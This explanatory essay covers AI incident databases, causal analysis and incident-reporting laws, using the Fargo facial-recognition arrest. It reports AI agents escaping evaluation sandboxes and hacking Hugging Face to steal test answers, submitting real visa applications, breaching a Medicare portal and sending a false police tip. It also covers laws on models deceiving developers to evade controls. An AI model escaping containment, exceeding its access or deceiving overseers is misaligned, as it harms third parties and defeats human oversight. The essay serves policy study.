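# AI incident reporting and the structural causes of harm it misses

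## What an incident record is and what a structural cause is

An AI incident is an event that implicates an artificial intelligence (AI) system in harm, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian or a face-matching program pointing police to the wrong person. Researchers and volunteers have collected such events in public databases since about 2018, and the European Union, California and New York have more recently passed laws that require some companies to report them. The practice comes from aviation, where investigators have recorded crashes and close calls for decades and flying has become very safe. Most AI incident records describe a single event. It is unclear whether a collection of them can also reveal the lasting conditions behind harm, such as commercial pressure or the way an organisation divides its work.

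The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1416* (2026) is a typical record. It covers the case of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who spent more than five months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, relied on a facial recognition match in a bank fraud case. Facial recognition software compares a photograph with a collection of others and returns the closest faces. The record has a title, a short description, the date of the arrest, a list of the parties and links to eight news reports. One of the reports, about layoffs at a Kenyan contractor for Meta, seems to have been included by mistake. A program also filled in three fields about cause, giving the main cause as "AI", the intent as "unintentional" and the timing as "post-deployment", meaning after the system went into use.

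A reader of all this still cannot tell why a detective sought a warrant based on a computer match, or whether the same thing is likely to happen in another city.

### The terms, applied to one arrest

Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, explained more of the story at a March 2026 press conference, which MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) covers. Fargo's police had no facial recognition software of their own, but police in neighbouring West Fargo did. While investigating a similar fraud, West Fargo police ran the fake identity cards that suspects had used through the software, and the search led to Lipps. They gave her name to Fargo's detectives, who "assumed wrongly", as Zibolski put it, that West Fargo had also submitted the banks' surveillance photographs.

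The photograph on a forged card may show someone other than the person carrying it. If the card bore Lipps's own picture, the software matched it correctly, and the database's label for the case, "lack of capability or robustness", wrongly attributes the failure to the software. West Fargo's detectives had the same match but decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case.

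The *proximate cause* of a harm is the failure or act that immediately preceded it, in this case the Fargo detective's request for an arrest warrant. *Contributing factors* make the harm more likely or worse without being enough to produce it. The detectives misunderstood what West Fargo had searched. Neither Zibolski nor the other senior officers knew that West Fargo had such software, according to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*. Other factors lengthened the detention. An unrelated probation matter held Lipps in Tennessee for months, and she then could not pay a $100,000 bond. She had been in the local jail since 30 October, but Zibolski told reporters that his department did not learn she was there until 5 December, according to the regional broadcaster Prairie Public (2026).

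Accident investigators use *root cause* to mean a condition whose correction would prevent similar events. In Fargo, the most likely root cause is the lack of a rule on facial recognition searches. The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), which now governs these searches, was first issued on 25 March 2026, the day after the press conference. Under this policy, a match is only a lead. Officers need a supervisor's approval before a search, should submit every image from the incident, and may not use other police departments' systems.

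Lipps alleges a deeper cause. In September 2026 she sued the city and the detective for $10 million, claiming that the department knew the risks of the technology but neither trained nor supervised its officers in using it, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). The city denies all her allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit, as Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported in December. What counts as the "root cause" therefore depends on how far an investigator looks. One might stop at the missing rule, while another might ask why a department that already used state and federal face-matching services seems to have had no such rule.

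A *structural cause* is a lasting condition of an organisation, market or regulatory system that makes many harms more likely. In the Lipps case it might be divided responsibility, with one department running the search, another acting on it, and nobody responsible for the inference in between. Or it might be that police forces acquire the software faster than they write rules for it. One arrest cannot confirm either hypothesis, because each is a claim about many cases. The Georgia branch of the American Civil Liberties Union lists Lipps's arrest with others in Detroit, Reno, Phoenix, New York and Orlando and rejects the idea that such arrests are isolated mistakes. That list makes a structural cause plausible but does not show which one it is.

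Other terms cover harm that has not happened. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. According to Lipps's complaint, she differed from the woman in the surveillance footage in build, facial features and tattoos. If a supervisor had noticed this and stopped the warrant, the episode would have been a near miss. A *hazard* is a condition or event that could plausibly lead to harm. In this case, the hazard was that West Fargo's matches could reach Fargo's detectives while nobody in charge of those detectives knew that the software existed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found that databases and laws differ on whether an event must do actual harm to count as an incident.

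### Where the databases came from

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the AI Incident Database. McGregor argued that companies kept making the same mistakes with AI because the field had no "collective memory" of its failures. One model for the database was aviation, which did have such a memory. Deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970, and McGregor credited the safety of flying partly to the industry's habit of archiving and analysing what went wrong. The other model was Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list that gives every known software flaw a number so that engineers can be sure they are discussing the same one.

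For the AI Incident Database, McGregor borrowed the searchable catalogue from aviation and the numbering from computer security, but not aviation's investigators. Entries in the aviation database are backed by flight data and an expert inquiry into both the machinery and the people, while those in the AI Incident Database are based mostly on newspaper articles. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the public databases contain only what someone has published or volunteered, and that fuller information could help identify causes, for instance by settling whether a company's instructions to the people who rate a model's answers had biased the model.

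Four public collections recur in this field:

- The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to submit reports and on human editors to sort them into numbered incidents. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460.
- The AIAAIC Repository (the letters stand for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a similar collection with a wider remit, which takes in public controversies. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes both as drawing mainly on news and trade media.
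- The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Language models sort its news articles automatically, and by Mengesha and colleagues' count it had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.
- The MIT AI Incident Tracker collects no events of its own. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* describes it as a classification of 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by risk, cause, harm and severity.

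All of them depend heavily on journalism, and so on what journalists notice. They also all use the event as their unit. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, called their own definition of an incident "eventy". Two years after the launch, there was a backlog of submissions that did not fit it. One was an article on the new risks that deepfakes pose to online relationships, which the editors did not count as an incident because it gave no specific example. They created a second category, the "issue", for harm that has yet to occur or come to light, which is roughly what the OECD calls a hazard. But an issue is still a report about what an AI system might do, so the category does not cover facts about a company, such as a habit of cutting its tests short.

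### Accident, misuse and structure

Writing on AI risk has a standard way of distinguishing events from the conditions behind them. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that analysts usually sorted risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which a person uses it unethically. Both categories direct attention to "the last step in a causal chain". Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective, in which analysts examine how a technology changes the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions, and how existing incentives and surroundings shape the technology.

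Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the railways of 1914. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced European governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so helped bring on the First World War. If that reading is right, the railways contributed to great harm while running as their builders intended and without anyone misusing them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also offer something close to a test, which is that a cause is structural if a change in one person's behaviour would have left the risk roughly the same. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set the snow moving.

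They apply this to the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had deliberately switched off the emergency braking. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the whole unit. A record with fields for entity, intent and timing, like the Lipps record, has no field for the threat to the unit's budget.

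Most harms would belong in more than one of the three categories, so the categories work better as separate questions about the same event. Lipps's arrest, for example, involved a software match, a careless inference and a gap between two police departments. The structural question is the hardest to answer from a single case. In the Uber case, the evidence of what the engineers were afraid of was unusually good, but we still have to judge whether calmer management would have prevented the crash. To get beyond judgement, one would want to compare many cases.

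### A cause that every case shares

The obvious way to look for causes of harm is to compare cases that ended in harm with cases that did not, and to suspect whatever is much more common among the harmful ones. Epidemiologists have used this method for generations, but "Sick individuals and sick populations" (Geoffrey Rose, 1985) explains why it fails for a certain kind of cause.

Rose imagined a population in which everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day. Researchers who compared lung cancer patients with healthy people would find differences in inherited susceptibility but not in smoking, and would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. They would be right that genes determined which smokers fell ill, but they would not know why lung cancer was so common. Rose used the example to show that why a particular person gets a disease and why a population has so much of it are different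 questions, and that answering one may not help answer the other. His real example was blood pressure. Researchers could study why some London civil servants had higher blood pressure than others, but the whole London range was higher than that of Kenyan nomads, and a study confined to London could not have explained why.

Epidemiologists treat this as a practical limit on what a study can find. *A Case-Case Comparison of Campylobacter coli and Campylobacter jejuni Infection* compares patients infected with one food-poisoning bacterium to patients infected with a close relative, and warns that any source of infection common to both groups will go undetected or look weaker than it is. *Design Issues in Small-Area Studies of Environment and Health* states that a study's power to identify a cause depends largely on how much exposure to that cause varies among the people in it.

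An invented example shows how this would go for AI. Imagine 100 deployments of AI systems, all of them after shortened testing because every company was racing for the same season. Ten of the deployments cause harm. An analyst who has full information on all 100 draws up this comparison:

| Condition | Among the 10 harmful deployments | Among the 90 harmless deployments |
|---|---|---|
| No human reviewer | 7 (70%) | 18 (20%) |
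| Shortened testing | 10 (100%) | 90 (100%) |

The missing reviewer stands out. Of the 25 deployments without a reviewer, 7 caused harm (28%), compared with 3 of the 75 with one (4%). This finding is real, and a company would do well to act on it. Shortened testing, meanwhile, looks irrelevant. Collecting more of the same data would not correct that impression, since a million deployments from the same race would yield the same two figures of 100%.

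An incident database contains only the harmful deployments, so its users have less information than this analyst. They would learn that 7 of the 10 had no reviewer and, if anyone had recorded it, that all 10 had shortened testing, but they couldn't tell whether either figure was unusual.

In a second hypothetical population of 100 deployments, by companies that tested in full, 4 cause harm. The difference between 10 in 100 and 4 in 100 is the first sign that testing matters. If testing explains the whole difference, shortened tests account for 6 of the original 10 harms.

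Something other than full testing may explain the difference in harm rates. It could be due to chance. With only 100 deployments in each group, a standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about minus 1 to plus 13 percentage points, so the two populations could have the same underlying rate. The companies that tested in full may also have used their systems for safer tasks, or had fewer users. They may have counted harm differently, which could bias the comparison in either direction, because a careful company may look harder for harm and find more of it, or be better at keeping it out of the news.

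Human reviewers are the hardest rival explanation to rule out. Suppose the careful companies kept a reviewer in every deployment. In the first population, deployments with a reviewer caused harm 4% of the time even after shortened testing, so a rate of 4% in the second population is what we would expect if full testing made no difference. Comparing only deployments that had reviewers would remove this difference between the populations. But if the deadline that shortened testing also led managers to drop reviewers, then dropping them is one of the ways the deadline caused harm, and an analyst who adjusts for it will underestimate the deadline's effect. We can't tell from the harm rates whether this happened, so someone has to ask inside the companies why the reviewers were missing.

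In practice, there may also be no second population to compare against if all the leading developers release their systems under the same competitive pressure. Researchers would have to look to another country or industry, or to the same companies before the race began, and each of these differs from the first population in many ways besides the pressure.

### What event records are good for

A defender of the databases can accept all of this and reply that they were built to show what can go wrong when someone deploys a system, not to explain structure. One example is enough for that purpose. McGregor imagines a risk officer at a social network that is about to launch automatic translation. The officer searches the database and finds that police arrested a user after his "good morning" was mistranslated as "attack them". The officer can see from this case that the company should label its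 translations as machine-generated, without knowing how often such errors happen or what commercial pressures lay behind this one. McGregor adds that once a failure is on record, other companies can no longer claim ignorance of it.

The neutrality was also deliberate. The database was sponsored by the Partnership on AI, a body of companies and civil society groups whose members disagreed so sharply that they could not even agree to endorse a competition to reduce bias in image recognition. McGregor therefore left analysis to outsiders, who could add their own classifications. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, the database's editors Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that it is sometimes impossible to know whether a harm would have occurred without the AI system, let alone without some condition further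 back in the causal chain. They do not see this as a reason to stop reporting incidents, since similar doubts have never stopped reporting in aviation or cybersecurity.

This defence seems right about warnings, but it is weaker as a description of how people now use the records. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) presents the tracker as a way to identify patterns and communicate trends to policymakers, and mentions that the *World Disasters Report* and *Time* have used its output for that purpose. Readers who take a trend from such a source will naturally ask what is driving it, and Rose's argument applies to them whatever the founders intended.

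The Fargo case is still good evidence for the defenders. The first press reports of Lipps's arrest appeared on 11 March 2026, and two weeks later the police had a policy that dealt with most of what had gone wrong. Nobody had to compare her case with searches that did no harm, or find a second group of police departments for comparison. But the policy applies only in Fargo, and a detective elsewhere who receives a match from the next town works under whatever rules their own city has.

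## Deciding what must be reported

No AI law required anyone to report the arrest of Angela Lipps. The AI Incident Database has a record of it because journalists covered her story. Most uses of AI are likewise not subject to any AI law that requires incidents to be reported. Mengesha and colleagues found that by May 2026 only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws specifically requiring reports of AI incidents. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count China, where a 2023 regulation requires providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government.

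Anyone who writes such a law must first decide what a report is about. Wei and Heim, who compared incident reporting in nine American industries from aviation to dams, distinguish four stages at which a reporting system can pick up a problem. Suppose a hospital buys a triage program that underrates chest pain in women. While the program is still being tested, the flaw is a hazard. Once the hospital starts using the program, Wei and Heim would call the flaw a "situation". If a nurse overrules the program and gets a patient to a cardiologist in time, that is a near miss, and if the patient goes home and has a heart attack, it is a harm event.

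A reporting system that starts at the earlier stages will receive more reports, but each will be weaker evidence. All four stages concern a single AI system and what happens to it. A report could also cover an event that keeps recurring, where the number matters more than any single instance, or a condition of the organisation, such as a hospital that never budgets for testing what it buys. Hardly any current rules cover either.

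### How the databases draw the line

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm event that implicates an AI system. According to McGregor and colleagues, most decisions about whether something is an incident depend on whether somebody claims that it meets the criteria. The editors don't have to establish the harm themselves, but they can't record one that nobody has alleged.

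An article about a Chinese AI "prosecutor" did not qualify as an incident because the harm had not happened yet, and an article about altered street signs that fool image recognition did not qualify because nobody had exploited the weakness. Such articles can count as issues instead. As worded, that category also covers harm that is already happening unnoticed, but in practice someone would have to publicly voice a suspicion of the harm before anyone had confirmed it.

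The database's third category, the *variant*, is an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as one already on file. McGregor and colleagues expected generative models to produce large numbers of near-identical incidents, and they wanted to keep the inputs that had caused harm as material for safety tests. Variants are the closest the database comes to recording a recurring event, but they don't give a rate because nobody records how often the same system worked properly. Variants must also involve the same systems, so if two companies' products fail in the same way for the same reason, the database lists two separate incidents. A cause that runs across a whole industry, such as a race to release products, could therefore never show up as a set of variants.

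The AI Incident Database counts close calls as incidents, while the OECD calls them hazards and counts only actual harm as an incident. The OECD's definition is wider in another way, because it includes any "event, circumstance or series of events" that leads to harm directly or indirectly. A hiring tool that has been unfair for years could count as a circumstance, but the OECD's monitor will contain only circumstances that a journalist has written about.

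### The laws as they stand in December 2026

Laws can reveal information that journalists cannot get, because they require the companies that hold it to report it. The table below lists the main laws. The European deadlines come from *Article 73* of the EU AI Act and from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the European Commission published in 2025. The deadlines for the American states come from *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

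| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives it | Causal analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authority, which tells the Commission | Provider must investigate; depth not specified |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | The EU's AI Office | Under the voluntary Code only |
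| California, SB 53 | Frontier AI developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | State Office of Emergency Services | None |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Frontier AI developers | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | State authorities | None |
| US federal practices (voluntary) | Developers training and testing advanced agents | Control incident or near miss | White House demands immediate disclosure | Federal agencies | Yes |

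**Article 73** applies to "high-risk" systems, meaning those built into certain regulated products and those for listed uses such as hiring, education and policing. Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
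- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could spoil a later inquiry into the causes. The article does not specify how far back the investigation must go. A provider that found and replaced a faulty data file would apparently have done enough, even if the file was faulty because managers had cut the time for checking it.

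The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says the first purpose of the reporting duty is to give early warning, so that authorities can spot "potentially harmful patterns". Yet the duty applies to one incident at a time. The closest thing to a pattern in Article 73 is the widespread infringement, an unlawful act or omission that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. Under the draft, a widespread infringement needs reporting only if it is also a serious incident.

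Sources disagree about when Article 73 begins to apply. An online edition of the Act gives 2 August 2026. Latvia's central bank, in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, gives 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, and still describes the Commission's guidance as a draft. The discrepancy seems to come from an amendment that came into force in July 2026. It postponed the sections of the Act that classify systems as high-risk and set requirements for them, but not Article 73, which is in a different chapter. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, points out that dates the amendment does not address are unchanged. So Article 73 has probably applied on paper since August 2026, but in practice it has no high-risk systems to govern until the classification rules apply on the later dates.

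The amended Act also largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when those rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. But a private employer could buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for a decade without the tool's maker ever having to report an incident.

**Article 55** covers general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, and its duties already apply. Providers must track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules for these models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

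The Code of Practice goes further than the Act. Companies that sign it commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and to including a root-cause analysis and any connected patterns they have noticed, such as data on near misses. The Code comes closer to structural reporting than any other European rule, but it still falls short. The root-cause analysis covers the model's outputs, the inputs and the safeguards that failed, so it can leave out the company's deadlines or staffing. Companies report near misses only after a serious incident has happened. Mengesha and colleagues add that reports under the two articles go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has a duty to combine or publish them.

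**The American state laws** are narrower. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois share one definition of a "critical safety incident", with four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Reports need to include little more than the date and a brief summary. Only California's law is in force now, and New York's and Illinois's take effect at the beginning of 2027.

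No federal statute clearly requires American companies to report AI incidents, but in October 2026 the White House began building a reporting process after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over several months. The model had been unable to load a practice form and had found the real one on a State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and assigned an official to design a reporting channel. Three agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then published voluntary practices for training and testing advanced agents.

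These practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. They define near misses separately and call for root-cause analysis. Of the American documents, they set the lowest threshold and give the most attention to causes, but companies are free to ignore them.

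Companies elsewhere have set their own timetable for reporting incidents. When an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised. Fischer and Presta cite the episode as one reason governments are now moving to write firmer rules.

### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

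The first serious test of these definitions came in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of an isolated evaluation environment and hacked Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the evaluation. OpenAI notified the EU authorities. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

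Before the officials' statement, Arnold and Llerena had explained in the legal publication *Lawfare* why the state laws might not apply. Nobody was hurt and the damage was limited, so only the fourth category could apply, and all of its conditions must be met. The models may have deceived OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But they may just have used every means available, and the public accounts at the time did not settle whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The condition about testing was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking skill on set tasks, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet. Greater hacking ability makes a disaster somewhat more likely, but so does almost any improvement in a model, and this breach came nowhere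 near causing mass casualties.

Arnold and Llerena think the definition is backwards. An outsider often needs the details of an incident to judge whether a model was deceptive or whether risk has increased. A report is supposed to provide those details, but the law requires one only if the answer to both questions is already yes.

This objection seems right, and it applies to more than catastrophes. A developer that is unsure whether its model was deceptive has an easy reason to conclude that it was not, and outsiders will not have the evidence to dispute that.

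The European position is not much clearer. According to Fischer and Presta, the breach arguably fell outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident because it caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Commission has stated that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. A second *Lawfare* article, Bastians and Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), concludes that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing at all.

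OpenAI's decision to notify the AI Office therefore does not prove that it had to. The regulator judged the notification insufficient and opened an investigation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed in their safety practices. OpenAI could not have answered these questions on a form for reporting one incident, because they concern a series of events and the organisations behind them.

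The attack also had a victim that could disclose it. Hugging Face did so on 16 July, five days before OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. If the models had escaped without touching anyone else's property, no outside company would have noticed, and the legal argument for a report would have been even weaker. The new federal definition of a control incident would cover both the attack and such an escape, but only for developers who choose to follow it.

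### Four invented cases

The same definitions give very different results when the harm is small, slow or spread out. Consider four hypothetical cases:

1. An automated car kills a pedestrian.
2. A hiring tool slightly disadvantages one group for three years. It passes 28% of the group's applicants to the interview stage when a fair tool would have passed 30%.
3. One laboratory has fifty minor containment failures in a year. Each time, an AI agent under test gets out of its restricted environment, and staff stop it before it does any damage.
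4. A chatbot has ten million conversations about health in a year and answers badly in 0.1% of them, or 10,000.

| Definition | Automated car | Hiring tool | Containment failures | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incident | Issue at most, until someone documents the harm | An incident with variants, if they become public | Incidents for the victims who become known |
| OECD | Serious incident | Incident, as a "circumstance" | Hazards | Incidents where harm is known, otherwise hazards |
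| EU, Article 73 | No, because vehicle law applies instead | Doubtful | No | Usually no |
| EU, Article 55 | No | No | Probably not | Only for a death or serious harm traceable to the model |
| California and New York | No | No | Probably not | No |
| US federal practices | No | No | Yes, as control incidents or near misses | No |

Everybody would call only the car case an incident, yet none of the AI laws covers it. The EU leaves cars to its vehicle approval rules, and the American state laws apply to frontier models. This gap matters less than it seems because crashes have their own reporting channels. Mengesha and colleagues rank vehicle crash filings among the most authoritative sources of data on AI harm.

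By some measures, the hiring tool does more damage than the car, and its damage is much easier to miss. Suppose 50,000 people from the disadvantaged group apply over the three years. The tool passes 14,000 of them to interview, while a fair tool would pass 15,000, so 1,000 people miss out on an interview because of its bias. But the tool rejects 36,000 people from the group, and a fair tool would also have rejected 35,000 of them. The chance that bias caused any one applicant's rejection is therefore 1,000 in 36,000, or just under 3%.

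The Commission's draft guidance treats an AI system as the cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it, or probably would not have. If the harm is a lost interview, no individual applicant's case comes close to meeting this test, even though the tool certainly harmed about a thousand of them. The test is easily met if the harm is discrimination, since there would have been none without the tool. The guidance points towards this second reading, because it lists a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender as an example of a reportable infringement. However, it limits reporting to infringements that interfere significantly with people's rights on a large scale, and a provider could argue that a gap of two percentage points excludes nobody and is not significant.

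Even a provider that accepted the duty would first have to notice the gap. Deadlines under Article 73 start when the company becomes aware of the incident, and no single rejection would draw its attention. Discrete events can also go unnoticed for a while. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and Hoefer reports that the company detected it only in late September. A slight bias in hiring is less conspicuous than a police tip, and might continue for its full three years without triggering a deadline.

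The containment failures, by contrast, can go unreported because legal thresholds apply to each event separately. None of the fifty caused harm, and none on its own shows a material increase in catastrophic risk, so a laboratory could have all fifty without having to report any to California. Together they are much more worrying. If each failure had an independent 1% chance of turning into something serious, the chance that at least one of the fifty would do so was about 40%. Only an official who could see the total would know to ask why the laboratory's management let tests continue in an environment that leaked about once a week.

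Neither Article 55 nor SB 53 fully covers the chatbot. Article 55 may require a report if a user dies and the provider finds a probable link to the model, but not if the provider merely learns that the model answers badly once in a thousand conversations. SB 53 sets a threshold of fifty deaths or serious injuries and counts only those that arise from a single incident, so fifty separate deaths over a year would not meet it.

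The AI Incident Database has handled real cases of this kind more flexibly. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, which they estimated represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of these must come from three composite narratives, one of which was based on figures OpenAI had released about its users. So an event database can record a diffuse harm, provided that the company chooses to publish a number. But anyone who counts entries will give that harm the same weight as a single death.

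### The case for a high threshold

The thresholds are high enough to miss these cases, but the people who set them had reasons. The Commission's draft guidance says that focusing on serious incidents filters out reports that would need no action or even attention from authorities. The draft's examples of incidents and malfunctions include misclassifications and temporary downtime, which any large system produces constantly. If reporting each of the chatbot's 10,000 bad answers took one hour, the provider would need more than five people working full-time for a year, and government staff would then have to read the reports.

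Too many minor reports would also delay the response to urgent ones. A two-day deadline for reporting damage to critical infrastructure is useful only if an official reads the report when it arrives. And companies need to know in advance what they must report. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes broad criticism from industry that the terms of Article 3(49) are vague or undefined, and a lower threshold would bring more borderline cases under those terms.

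Arnold and Llerena reply that the burden depends on what a report has to contain. The state laws require little more than a date and a summary, so they could cover many more events with little added burden. Lawmakers could keep the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. Companies could report less urgent events periodically, anonymising and combining their cases.

Annual totals seem a good answer to the worry about burden, and they show that defenders of high thresholds have assumed one report per event. Fifty separate reports of harmless escapes may well be noise, but a single line stating that a laboratory had fifty escapes this year, up from four the year before, is informative and takes minutes to read. The argument from speed does not apply either, because nobody needs an annual total within two days.

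Another reason to keep the two kinds of report apart is that, as Wei and Heim observe, reporting systems rarely both teach lessons and hold companies responsible, since people who fear a penalty will not volunteer their mistakes. In its draft, the Commission claims both aims for Article 73. A high threshold makes sense where a report can lead to sanctions, because a company should not face an investigation over every misclassification, but much less sense for spotting patterns, because most of the events that form them are too small to punish.

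Periodic totals would still require someone to define an escape. Careful companies find more of their own failures, so a regulator would also need to know how many tests each company had run and how closely it had watched them.

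## Collecting reports and recording causes

An incident that meets the definition is recorded only if someone notices it and reports it. Under the reporting laws, that person works for the company that built the system. Public databases nearly always rely on a journalist to write about the incident and a volunteer to submit the article. Both routes miss many incidents, and the reporting forms have little room for causes outside the AI system.

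### What journalists and volunteers pass on

*From Incidents to Insights*, by Isabel Richards, Claire Benn and Miri Zilka, describes how incidents get into the AI Incident Database. Newspapers prefer events that are surprising or controversial. Only a very small fraction of their stories about AI harm reach the database, and almost all of those are in English. A handful of people submit hundreds of articles each, so the collection also reflects their interests and free time. It has seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, and Richards and her co-authors think this may be because a small team of editors submitted many of the articles. One frequent submitter said they stopped looking for articles on an incident when the new ones were no longer interesting or when they ran out of time.

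This affects dull harms most. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) suspects that the database has too few cases of what she calls integration harm, in which a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where it is used. The database does include the scheduling software at Starbucks, which cut the company's costs by giving workers unpredictable shifts and incomes. The software didn't malfunction, and the harm clearly came from what management had set it up to do. If such cases are underrepresented, the database will make organisational causes look rarer than they are.

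The people who know most about a failure usually work for the company that built or used the system. In 2023 the database's editors began tagging official responses, meaning public statements by an organisation allegedly responsible, hoping to learn what had gone wrong and what the organisation had changed. To see what this had produced, Richards, Benn and Zilka downloaded the database on 10 March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. They sorted all the incidents by who built the system, who used it and who was harmed, then read the 638 reports on the 48 incidents with at least one tagged response. Finally, they compared incidents that had a response with similar ones that did not.

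Since the tagging began, 5.8% of new incidents have been tagged as having a response, but this overstates the true rate because only five of the 163 reports tagged as responses met the editors' definition. Most of the others were remarks to journalists or reactions from people with no responsibility for the system, such as parents and legislators. The remarks to journalists often blamed a supplier or a customer. When a program for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its maker had advertised, the maker's spokesperson said that customers had been able to adjust it. No company seems to have sent a response directly to the database. The five reports that met the definition promised improvement but did not explain what the company had learned.

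Richards and her co-authors conclude that the database has not achieved its original aim of helping engineers avoid each other's mistakes, but that it is a good record of how society reacts to them. The evidence for the first conclusion is strong, but the second is based partly on small numbers. Incidents in which one known organisation both built and ran the system make up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with a response, or about 16 cases. Incidents in which both the builder and the operator are unknown, most of them deepfakes, make up 9.4% of the database and 29% of the incidents with a response, or about 14 cases. One deepfake case at a New Jersey high school had 21 tagged responses, from parents, the school, the police and politicians.

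One of their comparisons bears on structural causes. Among the incidents in which a company's own system harmed its users, seven had responses. In three, public authorities had held the company to account, in some cases under existing trade or data law. In the other four, the company mostly just acknowledged the problem or switched off a feature for a while. This pattern is what one would expect if companies explained themselves only when a regulator made them, but seven cases can't establish that.

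### How aviation gets people to talk

American aviation had a version of this problem in December 1974, when TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. They reported it, and United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

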